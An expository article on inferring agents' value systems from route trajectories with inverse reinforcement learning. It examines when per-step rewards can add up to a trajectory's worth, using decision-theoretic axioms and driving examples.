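# Inferring agents' values from state-action trajectories under additive per-step rewards

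## Behaviour as a sequence of states and actions, and values as rankings of such sequences

Value system learning is the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour how much importance the agent gives to values such as efficiency, fairness or care for others. The agent may be a person or software acting on a person's behalf. The field describes behaviour as a series of steps, an approach taken from reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible. It also draws on moral psychology and ethics for the idea that people rank courses of action by their values, and that two people who agree on what a value means may still disagree on how much it matters.

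Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) apply the inverse approach to human values. They do so because software agents that negotiate for people need an explicit record of what those people care about, but engineers who write such records by hand tend to get them wrong, and value surveys take a great deal of human labour. Their running example is a driver who chooses a route.

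### Roads, turns and routes

A state-transition system consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function. In the road example each state is a directed road segment, meaning a stretch of road between two junctions together with the direction of travel, and each action is the choice of the next segment at the junction ahead. The transition function gives, for a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, the probability of arriving in s′ after doing a in s:

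T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a)

On an ordinary map all these probabilities are 0 or 1, because a driver who turns into Mill Lane always ends up there. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a simulated network that is deterministic in this sense, a 714-segment extract of the Shanghai road map. For simplicity, they let every road carry unlimited traffic.

The transition function takes only the present state and action as inputs, so what happens next does not depend on anything earlier. This is called the Markov property. Whether it holds depends largely on how the modeller defines the states. If the states were junctions, and drivers coming from the north could not turn left at one of them, the possible next places would depend on where the driver came from, and the property would fail. It holds when the states are directed segments, because each segment includes the direction of approach. If the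 fuel tank can run dry, what happens next also depends on the fuel level. Adding ten fuel levels to each state restores the property but increases the number of states from 714 to 7,140. Almost any piece of history can be included in the state in this way, but doing so creates more states to learn about.

A trajectory is the sequence of state-action pairs that the agent passes through:

τ = ((s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ))

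A driver's trajectory records each road she was on and the turn she took there until she reached her destination, but not her reasons. It might record that on Station Road she turned into Mill Lane, and on Mill Lane she turned onto the ring road. She chooses these turns according to a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy covers every road segment on the map, while a trajectory covers only the ones she used. If neither the roads nor her policy involve chance, she will produce the same trajectory every time she sets out from the same place. If her policy is partly random, it yields many different trajectories, and an observer needs a good number of them to estimate the policy.

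Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent norms, such as traffic rules, only through the transition function. An action that breaks a norm leads to different states depending on whether somebody detects and punishes the violation. For example, if cameras catch one in ten cars in a bus lane, taking the lane leads to "in the bus lane, fined" with probability 0.1 and to "in the bus lane, not fined" with probability 0.9, so the modeller needs two states for the same stretch of road. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, point out that even a norm that nobody can break fits this scheme, as the limiting case in which detection is certain.

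A driver who avoids the bus lane out of respect for the law may therefore leave the same logs as one who avoids it for fear of the fine. To tell them apart, the modeller would have to add lawfulness to the list of values and attach a penalty to turning into the lane, whether or not there is a camera.

### From a word to a ranking

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define human values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, a deliberately loose definition taken from Osman and d'Inverno. Formally, a value is a label, such as "efficiency". An alignment function gives the label meaning in a particular domain by assigning each trajectory a number for how far it promotes or demotes the value. For efficiency, the number could be the negative of the travel time, and for sustainability, the negative of the fuel consumption, so the best-aligned route has the score closest to zero. Each alignment function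 also ranks the trajectories from least to most aligned with its value.

The grounding is the list of alignment functions, one for each value. It largely determines what the values mean, because the same word can mean different things in different settings. Montes and Sierra give the example of equality, which may mean redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of chores between partners at home. The Shanghai simulation has three values, sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and its grounding uses fixed costs per unit of road length. Before rescaling, a primary road has costs of 14.29 for time, 12 for fuel and 30 for discomfort, while a residential street has costs of 66.67 for time, 20 for fuel and 1 for discomfort. "Comfort" here therefore roughly means staying off fast roads. Many drivers would object to that definition, but the mathematics does not depend on whether the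 word fits.

An agent's value system is its own ranking of trajectories, built on the grounding. This ranking is a weak order: the agent can compare any two trajectories, its comparisons are consistent, and ties are allowed. In ordinary usage, a value system is more like a list of priorities, and an agent's ranking of trajectories can differ from what such a list would suggest. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability but still prefers the slower of two routes because it saves so much fuel.

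A value system function represents the ranking by combining a trajectory's alignments into a single number. Only the order of these numbers matters, so doubling every number, or adding five to each, gives another function for the same value system. An observer can therefore try to recover any function that ranks trajectories as the agent does, without needing to recover the agent's own numbers, if it has any.

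In this model, all agents in a domain share one grounding, and only their value systems differ. This makes the weights of two drivers comparable, because they are weights on the same things. It is also restrictive, since people who all care about fairness may mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of the work. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), relaxes this assumption somewhat. It gives each member of a society their own grounding and assumes only that these groundings nearly agree, as they arguably do in medicine. It also defines alignment first as a ranking, and then introduces numbers to represent that ranking. A ranking can show that one route is more efficient than another, but not by how much. That is enough for a single value, but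 trading efficiency against sustainability also requires the size of the differences.

In the trajectory model, a human value is a standard for judging whole trajectories. It differs from a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. For example, the estimated time to arrival on a navigation device, with the sign reversed, is a value function for travel time. A slow slip road may still score highly on this function because it leads to a motorway. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposed that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's own value function through positive and negative feeling. The trajectory model does not depend on this psychological hypothesis.

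### Earlier models with values on the transitions

Attaching values to the steps of a transition system is an older idea. In its simplest version, a step is marked only as promoting or demoting a value. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, define a value-based transition system as one in which some transitions are labelled with the values they promote or demote. Their example is a robot going to a pharmacy. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. It can keep to the normal path, which promotes privacy, and then cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety. Or it can keep to the path and cross safely but step into water, which is bad for a robot.

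Their value system ranks the values themselves, with safety above the robot's own good condition and that above privacy. To choose a plan, they set up arguments for and against each one. An argument succeeds against an opposing one unless it rests on a less important value. The wet but safe plan survives because the argument from safety outranks every argument against it. They count a plan as promoting a value if at least one of its steps does, without adding anything up across steps. The same plan can therefore both promote and demote safety, and ten dangerous crossings count no more than one.

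Work on norms introduced numerical preferences. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) let an agent's preference between two states, with respect to one value, range from −1 to 1. A norm changes which states actions lead to. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, being paid adds four fifths of a person's salary to what they have, instead of all of it. To score a norm, they take all paths that are possible under it and average the preference for the later state over the earlier one across all transitions in those paths. Because listing all paths is rarely feasible, they suggest sampling some at random. They call the formula an initial proposal and mention alternatives, such as giving more weight to the distant future or considering whether preferences rise steadily or fluctuate.

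Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate this model with a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The norm "always drive slow" scores exactly 0 on safety, and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The first score is 0 because the measure counts only changes, and a car that starts safe and stays safe has none, however long it drives. Barez and Torr note in a footnote that preferences might not be additive, and they had not tested the formalism on data.

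Montes and Sierra go further and judge a set of norms by the outcome it leads a society to, which they define as the last state visited. Earlier states and actions count only if they affect that last state.

The 2026 model keeps the numerical scores but applies them to one agent's trajectory, whereas the work on norms scores a rule over everything that agents might do under it. It also totals the scores, while Sierra and colleagues average them. Twenty equally unpleasant road segments are ten times as bad as two if the scores are totalled, but no worse if they are averaged. Totalling seems right for fuel and travel time, but less obviously so for a value like fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also want to learn the labels or preferences that somebody supplies by hand in the earlier models.

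All the numerical models judge conduct by how much of a value it brings about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their own model consequentialist, or utilitarian, and it has no separate place for duties and virtues. They use the label more loosely than moral philosophers do, since utilitarians usually add up well-being across persons, while this model adds over steps and values within a single agent's ranking. They don't claim that people deliberate this way, and they cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgement is mostly quick intuition. They hypothesise only that such a model can reproduce the results of human deliberation closely enough for artificial agents to use, and they leave testing this in real-world settings to future work.

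### Two kinds of data

An observer can learn about values from behaviour or from comparisons. Observed behaviour is a set of trajectories that the agent chose, such as a month of a driver's trips. A comparison is a pair of trajectories and a person's judgement of which is better. That person need not have produced either trajectory.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons between trajectories, with a separate set for each value, and then use observed behaviour to find out how the individual agent weighs the values. Each comparison comes with a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that both trajectories serve the value equally well and a number near 1 means that the first serves it far better. In the paper on societies, they use comparisons for both purposes, and each comparison needs to state only which trajectory ranks higher or that there is no difference.

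Comparisons are useful because behaviour shows an agent's favourite option but little about how the agent ranks the others. Suppose a driver has three ways to work and always takes the motorway. Any reward function that ranks the motorway first fits her record perfectly, whether it ranks the ring road above the city centre or below it. Asking her, or someone who knows what efficiency means in that town, which of those two is better would resolve the ambiguity. But questions take up people's time, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect behavioural records to be comparatively easy to collect.

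### Three assumptions

So far, an alignment function may assign any number to any trajectory, and an agent may combine these numbers in any way. If both were this unrestricted, an observer could infer little from either kind of data, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make three assumptions to restrict them.

- Additivity: the alignment of a trajectory with a value equals the sum of per-step rewards along it, a per-step reward being a number that belongs to a single state-action pair.
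- Linear weights: an agent's ranking of trajectories follows a weighted sum of their alignments with the different values, in which no weight is negative.
- Rational choice: the agent chooses the trajectories that its value system ranks highest, exactly or with random error, and lets other considerations decide only when there is a tie.

In symbols, with R for the per-step reward that goes with a value v, additivity reads

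A(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

and the right-hand side is what reinforcement learning calls the return. For travel time this is hardly an assumption at all, since the time a trip takes simply is the sum of the times spent on its segments. For other values it is a substantive claim about how people judge, and a ranking of trajectories has to meet further conditions, which decision theorists state as axioms, before any sum of per-step rewards can reproduce it.

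With linear weights and three values, the observer has to find only two numbers, the proportions between the three weights, because the ranking depends on nothing else about them. A weight of zero means the agent is indifferent to that value, and the model cannot represent an agent that wants a value demoted. Because the weights are linear and the rewards additive, the agent behaves as if each turn at each junction had a single reward, the weighted sum of its rewards for efficiency, comfort and sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call a transition system with one such list of rewards per value a Markov value decision process. The observer must also assume that the driver chooses rationally, since otherwise the routes in the driver's log would not be evidence of what the driver prefers.

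## What it means for the worth of a trajectory to be a sum

Under the additivity assumption, a trajectory's alignment with a value is the total of its per-step rewards. Additivity alone places almost no restriction on how trips are scored. Given any scoring of complete and partial trips that gives 0 to a trip that has not begun, a modeller can set the reward for each step to the change in the score when the driver takes that step. The rewards along a trip then add up to its final score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this construction and notes that the reward for a step may depend on the whole history before it. The assumption restricts the model by requiring the reward to depend only on the present state and action. Turning into Mill Lane must then add the same amount to every trip that includes it, whether it comes after a quiet drive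 or an hour of traffic.

Decision theorists have worked out the conditions that preferences must meet for such rewards to exist. Their results apply to any consistent standard of comparison, so "preferring" one route to another can also mean judging it more efficient or more comfortable. The additivity assumption requires the conditions to hold for each value separately, and if they do, they also hold for an agent's weighted sum of the values.

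### Lotteries and the four axioms

A ranking of three routes does not show how much more a driver likes one than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this in the 1940s by ranking lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, for example an even chance of the motorway or the city centre, depending on whether a bridge is open. Suppose a driver likes the motorway best, then the ring road, then the city centre. If she would swap the ring road for a lottery between the other two only when the motorway has a probability of at least 0.8, the ring road's value to her is four fifths of the way from the city centre's value to the motorway's.

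*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, where L ≽ M means lottery L is at least as good as lottery M, and L ≈ M means they are equally good.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
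- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u for which the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Reasonable people may reject some of these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions completeness because some goals may not be comparable. Bowling and colleagues show that independence and continuity can fail when an agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another. Suppose a driver wants the fastest trip that keeps her expected fuel use within a budget. A route that exceeds the budget is unacceptable on its own, but it may become acceptable if she chooses at random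 between it and a more frugal one, so mixing can change her preference.

Continuity also fails if some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that utility is then a list of numbers in order of priority. A later number matters only if the earlier ones tie, so no single sum can reproduce the ranking.

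### Memoryless preferences and the multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the four axioms to lotteries over finite trajectories. This gives every trajectory a utility but does not connect the utilities of trajectories that share steps. Their running example is a small network in which two detours meet in a shared state and then part again. This is like a driver who leaves home by the coast road or the bypass, which meet at a bridge, and then goes on to a lake or a museum. She would prefer the coast road if the drive ended at the bridge, and from the bridge she prefers the lake.

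The four axioms allow her to prefer the lake if she came by the coast road and the museum if she came by the bypass. She would then have to remember her route in order to choose at the bridge. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude this with an axiom of memorylessness. For any trajectory τ, and any lotteries L and M over trajectories that start where τ ends,

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M

where τ·L means τ followed by L. With this axiom added, the utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ has the form

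u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

Memorylessness makes u(τ) and u(t·τ) rank all lotteries over what follows t in the same way. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit, so u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where the reward r(t) is the shift in the zero point and the positive multiplier m(t) is the change of unit. The utility of the empty trajectory is 0.

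So a modeller needs only two numbers per step, instead of one for every trajectory. But utility need not be a sum. Suppose the drive to the bridge is worth 2 by the coast road and 1 by the bypass, and the lake is worth 10 and the museum 8 to someone who feels well. The coast road is pleasant but winding, and leaves the driver carsick enough to enjoy whatever comes next only half as much. The value of what comes next is therefore multiplied by 0.5 after the coast road and by 1 after the bypass. If a route takes several steps, its multiplier is the product of the multipliers for those steps.

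| Trip | With the multiplier | As a plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road, lake | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Coast road, museum | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Bypass, lake | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Bypass, museum | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

With the multiplier, she prefers the lake whichever road she took, so her preferences are memoryless. Yet she ranks the coast road followed by the lake below the bypass followed by the museum, even though the coast road is the better drive and the lake is the better destination. A plain sum rules this out, because the total is higher whenever both parts are higher.

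### The axiom that makes it a sum

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries that start there, and let N and K be any lotteries at all. Then, for every probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1−p)K

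They admit the axiom is hard to interpret. One way to read it is that N and K serve as a yardstick for how much better L is than M. If K is better than N, the comparison tests whether L's advantage over M is large enough to make up for getting N instead of K. Memorylessness means the past cannot change which continuation is better, and additivity means it also cannot change by how much. The carsick driver violates additivity because the lake beats the museum by 2 after the bypass but only by 1 after the coast road.

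The proof that additivity forces every multiplier to be 1 takes a few lines. Let t be a step that ends in state s′, let τ be a trajectory that starts there and is not equivalent to stopping, and let ε be the empty trajectory at s′. The proof begins with a lottery that is as good as itself:

½τ + ½ε ≈ ½ε + ½τ

On each side, the axiom allows us to put t in front of the first half, since the empty trajectory at s′ and the step t both end in s′:

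½(t·τ) + ½ε ≈ ½t + ½τ

Now replace each trajectory by its utility. Since u(ε) = 0, doubling both sides gives

r(t) + m(t) u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

and therefore m(t) = 1. If every continuation after t is equivalent to stopping, the multiplier has no effect, and one may set it to 1 anyway. Utility is then the sum of the rewards, and conversely any such sum satisfies the axiom.

Additivity allows an agent to ignore the parts of a trajectory that are already fixed and improve each remaining part separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest checking whether a task has this property, but they note that this does not guarantee additivity.

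Whether preferences are additive also depends on what the states contain. If the modeller splits the bridge into "at the bridge, feeling well" and "at the bridge, carsick", the two detours no longer meet in a shared state. The lake can then have a reward of 10 from one state and 5 from the other, and the sums match the preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend adding information about the past to the state when preferences are not memoryless. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a related construction, with axioms for plans paired with a record of the past that a rule updates at each step. But if the modeller puts the entire history into the state, the result is again the trivial construction in which any scoring is a sum, so the assumption of additivity is informative only if the states are fairly coarse.

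### Is standing still worth the same everywhere?

Each state has its own empty trajectory, such as being at home and going nowhere, or being at the bridge and going nowhere. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat all of them as a single outcome with utility 0, which is a further assumption about preferences.

The proof that m(t) = 1 does not need it. Write e(s) for the utility of the empty trajectory at s, and let it differ from state to state. The same argument then gives

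(m(t) − 1)(u(τ) − e(s′)) = 0

so the multiplier is still 1 whenever going on differs in worth from stopping. What changes is the total, which becomes

u(τ) = e(s₀) + r(t₁) + … + r(tₙ)

where r(t) is now the utility of the step t minus the utility of standing still where it begins. In other words, the axioms by themselves deliver a sum plus an amount for the starting place, and the convention removes that amount.

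This makes no difference to a driver who compares routes from her front door, because they all start with the same e(s₀). It can matter when someone compares trips that begin in different places. The convention is harmless for travel time, because staying put adds no travel time wherever the trip begins, but it is more questionable for comfort, because sitting at home and sitting on the hard shoulder of a motorway may not be equally comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' formula has no term for the starting place, so it includes the same convention.

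### When only the end points matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's third axiom, path-obliviousness, applies to goals where the means do not matter. Their examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, in contrast to diving and figure skating, where judges mark the whole performance. Like additivity, the axiom lets one replace part of both lotteries without changing the preference. But the replacement may start in a different state and follow an entirely different path, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same.

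This implies additivity, and it reduces the sum to a difference:

u(τ) = φ(s_end) − φ(s_start)

The function φ assigns each state a number called its potential, and each step earns the change in potential from its start to its end. When the steps are summed, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the total is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In the example of the two detours, this reward makes the coast road and the bypass equally good ways to reach the bridge.

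Such a value would be useless for studying route choice, since all routes from home to work would be equally well aligned with it. Because of the convention about standing still, it also measures improvement rather than the quality of the result. A trip from a terrible place to a mediocre one can score higher than a trip from a good place to a slightly better one, and a round trip always scores 0. Montes and Sierra judge a society by the last state it reaches. This standard satisfies path-obliviousness but not the convention, because a society that stays in a good state scores higher than one that stays in a bad state.

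### Bowling and Pitis on the same question

Bowling and colleagues wanted to find out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. This is the claim, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. They too begin with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but they apply them to histories of observations and actions. Their fifth axiom is temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two lotteries A and B over histories, with a number γ(t) between 0 and 1,

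1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ≈ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

This expresses, in terms of preferences alone, that putting t in front of both A and B shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ(t). Together the five axioms are equivalent to u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), the earlier formula with a multiplier, except that the multiplier cannot exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, the fifth with γ(t) = 1 for every t is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity.

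Suppose γ(t) = 1 and a driver will make either a 10-minute or a 30-minute trip tomorrow, with equal probability. She must decide now which of the two will have a 10-minute delay for roadworks. Her trip will take either 20 or 30 minutes if she puts the delay on the short one, and either 10 or 40 if she puts it on the long one. If her utility is minus the total number of minutes, she will not care which she chooses, because the average is 25 minutes both ways.

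Histories in this framework are arbitrary sequences of observations and actions, independent of any particular environment. There is only one empty history, so there is no need to compare standing still in different places. However, the axioms also cover sequences that could never occur, such as being on Mill Lane one moment and in another city the next. Pitis (2019) objects to this kind of demand in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that it makes no sense to ask a chess player to evaluate a game that consists of the same pawn move repeated forever.

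Pitis instead compares pairs of a starting state and a policy, which he calls prospects. He does so because a trajectory shows what happened, but not the risks that the agent ran. From seven axioms he derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where U(s, a, Π) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π, and E is the expectation over the next state s′. The multiplier Γ may exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. He concedes that nobody has an obvious way to find out people's preferences over prospects, and this is one practical argument for working with trajectories despite his objection.

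In all three frameworks, consistent preferences over time lead to a reward and a multiplier, but a plain sum requires a further assumption. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function may capture an agent's preferences poorly unless those preferences satisfy the additivity axiom.

### Adding up a ranking and adding up amounts

Economists studied additive utility long before this. In 1959, Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which a sum represents a ranking of bundles of goods, and in 1960, Tjalling Koopmans did the same for discounted sums over streams of consumption. The central condition is that the parts are independent. For example, which of two main courses is better must not depend on the dessert.

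Their results do not carry over directly to trajectories, for two reasons. One is that they apply to product spaces, in which any choice for one part can go with any choice for the others, as in a three-course menu. Routes on a road map do not form a product space, because Mill Lane can be followed only by roads that lead out of it, and because routes differ in length. Most of the swaps that would test independence are therefore impossible, and the rest are possible only where routes meet, as at the bridge. In the extreme case, where every route contains a segment that no other route uses, a sum could reproduce any ranking of the routes, because the modeller could put each route's whole score on that segment. For this reason, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms than the earlier work.

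The other reason has to do with chance. An additive ranking of certain outcomes is a weaker property than additive utility over lotteries. Consider a driver with a train to catch, for whom each extra 10 minutes on the road is twice as bad as the 10 minutes before. For a trip of T minutes, let her utility be

u = 1 − 2^(T/10)

When she knows how long the trips will take, she always prefers the shorter one, so adding up the minutes predicts her ranking. But she cares which trip the roadworks delay. Her utilities for trips of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes are −1, −3, −7 and −15, so her expected utility is −5 if the short trip is delayed and −8 if the long trip is. These utilities follow the formula with a multiplier, in which each 10-minute step has a reward of −1 and doubles the utility of whatever follows. She is memoryless, and her ranking of trips of known length is additive, but she violates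 the additivity axiom.

The carsick driver illustrates the same gap. A sum could reproduce her ranking of the four complete trips by giving the bypass a higher score than the coast road, but it could not reproduce her preferences over gambles. One gamble gives an even chance of taking the coast road to the lake or the bypass to the museum. Another gives an even chance of taking the coast road to the museum or the bypass to the lake. Each road and each destination has probability one half in both gambles, so the two have the same expected value under any sum. Her expected utilities are 8 for the first and 8.5 for the second, so she prefers the second.

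Amounts matter even on a deterministic road map, where no one is gambling, because a weighted sum of several values depends on amounts as well as order. The combined ranking can change if minutes are replaced by another scale that ranks trips in the same way. Instead of using lotteries, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask how much better aligned one trajectory is than another. The answers also give information about amounts, but they need not agree with choices under risk. The driver with the train might well say that efficiency drops as much between a 30-minute and a 40-minute trip as between a 20-minute and a 30-minute one. Her judgements of efficiency would then be additive even though her choices between gambles are not.

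### Longer and shorter trajectories

When utility is a sum, the number of steps itself affects the total. If every step has a reward of −1, a three-step trip scores −3, which is higher than the −5 of a five-step trip. If we add 2 to every reward, each step is worth +1, so the trips score 3 and 5 and the longer one has the higher score.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which trajectories the agent prefers. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, but the zero point of the rewards is not, because the sum gives the empty trajectory a utility of 0. A step is therefore better than no step if its reward is positive, and worse if its reward is negative. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change these preferences. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, gets its meaning only from the preferences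 it represents. In this case, part of the meaning is whether the agent would rather go on or stop.

A modeller who scores the comfort of each road segment from 0 to 10 will accidentally reward detours. If the map contains a loop, the trip with the highest total never ends. Scoring discomfort from −10 to 0 avoids this, though it makes even a pleasant road slightly worse than no road. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking when all trajectories have the same number of steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Shanghai road network and also simulate a firefighter who acts for 50 steps. In the firefighter simulation, adding 2 to every reward would add 100 to every total.

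This also affects learning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learned total for every trajectory in the data differs from the true total by the same constant. An error of 2 per step would add 6 to a three-step trip and 10 to a five-step trip, so comparing them would reveal it if the data contained both. If all trips in the data have the same length, the error goes unnoticed, and it can reverse the order of trips when someone later applies the rewards to routes of different lengths.

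Averaging the rewards avoids this problem. Three steps at −1 and five steps at −1 both average −1, and adding 2 to each reward leaves them tied. But averaging violates even memorylessness. Suppose a modeller judges comfort by the average over road segments. One segment at 3 is then better than five segments at 2, but if a segment at 0 comes before both, the averages are 1.5 and about 1.67, so the order reverses. The driver would therefore have to remember how her trip began to decide how to continue it.

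Averages also depend on how finely the modeller divides the road. A route with two segments that cost 4 and 2 has an average cost of 3. Splitting the first segment into halves that cost 2 each lowers the average to 2, although the road hasn't changed and the total is still 6. For costs like fuel and time, this is a good reason to prefer a sum.

The conflict largely disappears for behaviour that never ends. Bowling and colleagues show that if one policy has a higher long-run average reward than another, its running total will eventually exceed the other's and stay higher.

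### What discounting changes

Reinforcement learning often uses a discounted sum, in which each reward counts for less the later it comes:

r(t₁) + γ r(t₂) + γ² r(t₃) + …

with γ between 0 and 1. This is the formula with a multiplier in which every step has the same multiplier γ. It satisfies memorylessness but not additivity.

Discounting makes the order of steps matter. Suppose a driver must take a good road, with reward −1, and a bad road, with reward −5. Without discounting, the total is −6 in either order. With γ = 0.9, it is −5.5 if the bad road comes last and −5.9 if it comes first, so the driver should leave the bad road until last. There is little reason to judge fuel consumption this way, since a litre burnt late in a trip uses as much fuel as one burnt early.

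Discounting weakens the effect of length but does not remove it. With γ = 0.9, three steps at −1 score −2.71 and five steps score about −4.10. Adding 2 to each reward still reverses the order. Discounting also limits the total, so an endless series of steps at −1 scores −10. If every trajectory is endless, adding a constant to each reward shifts all the totals equally and leaves their order unchanged.

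A discount can represent either impatience or a risk that the trip will end early. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a modeller can get the same effect as γ = 0.9 by leaving the rewards undiscounted and giving each step an extra 10 per cent chance of ending the interaction. Both interpretations lead to the same policies, but they can give a completed trip different values. The later parts of the trip count for less if γ represents impatience, whereas if it represents the risk of an early end, a completed trip is worth the plain sum of its rewards. The choice matters when people compare finished trajectories, which they know were not cut short.

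Pitis doubts that one fixed discount suits all reasonable preferences. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several walks that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, rewards fitted to the best policy and the walks with jumps make staying on the high path forever worth −30 and staying on the middle path worth −20, which reverses their true order. He shows that this happens for every fixed discount below 1, although a multiplier that varies from step to step can represent all the utilities.

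Yet an observer who saw only the agent's best behaviour would never notice the problem. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and a best policy exists, then for any fixed discount some reward function makes that policy optimal and gives it the correct utility. The errors affect only the ranking of inferior options. Records of what a perfectly rational driver chose therefore cannot show whether her values add up in the way the model assumes, but comparisons that include routes she would never take can.

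## Value judgements that do not add up step by step

Suppose a driver has time to collect only one friend from work. At home she phones either Ann or Ben to promise the lift. In either case she then drives down Mill Lane, where she turns left at the end for Ann or right for Ben. The transition system has a state Home with two actions, both leading to Mill Lane, and a state Mill Lane with two actions, one for each friend. We score a trip's reliability as 1 if she collects the friend she promised, and 0 if she doesn't.

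No reward on these states and actions can reproduce that judgement. Let a be the reward for turning left on Mill Lane and b the reward for turning right. If she promised Ann, turning left must give the higher total. The reward for the phone call is the same whichever way she turns, so a > b. If she promised Ben, the same reasoning gives b > a. The judgement violates memorylessness, the condition that the past cannot change which continuation is better. A positive multiplier on the phone calls would not help, because it changes only how much better one turn is than the other.

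### Turns, limits and apologies

Fairness between two people who take turns has the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben share a school run. There is one state, Morning, and two actions, "Ann drives" and "Ben drives", both of which lead to the next Morning. A two-day schedule is fair if each person drives once. If the actions have rewards a and b, the fair schedules total a + b, and the unfair ones total 2a and 2b. Since a + b is the average of 2a and 2b, no choice of rewards ranks the fair schedules above both unfair ones. Memorylessness fails again, because today's driver should be whoever did not drive yesterday.

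Suppose a limit allows a delivery driver at most three runs per shift. At the Depot she can either make another run, which brings her back to the Depot, or go home. A shift scores 0 if she keeps to the limit and −1 if she exceeds it. Shifts with one run and with two runs both score 0, so the reward for a run must be 0. But then a shift with four runs also totals 0 instead of −1. The scoring also violates memorylessness, because after one run, making another is as good as going home, but after three runs it is worse.

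A ban on a single step, such as turning into a closed street, is easier to express because the modeller can attach a penalty to that step. The penalty then applies each time the agent breaks the ban, and a large enough gain in some other value can outweigh it. A ban that no gain may outweigh violates continuity.

The apology is a milder case. A driver pulls out of a tight parking space, either carefully or so carelessly that she scrapes her neighbour's car. Either way, she then stands on the pavement and can knock on the neighbour's door to apologise or walk on. Suppose the four outcomes score as follows on consideration for others.

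| | Says sorry | Walks on |
|---|---|---|
| No scrape | 1 | 0 |
| Scrape | −1 | −4 |

Without a scrape, saying "sorry for parking so close" is a small courtesy worth 1. After a scrape, the apology is worth 3. Apologising is better in both cases, so memorylessness holds, but additivity fails because how much better depends on the past. Giving the careless step a reward of −4 and a multiplier of 3 reproduces all four scores.

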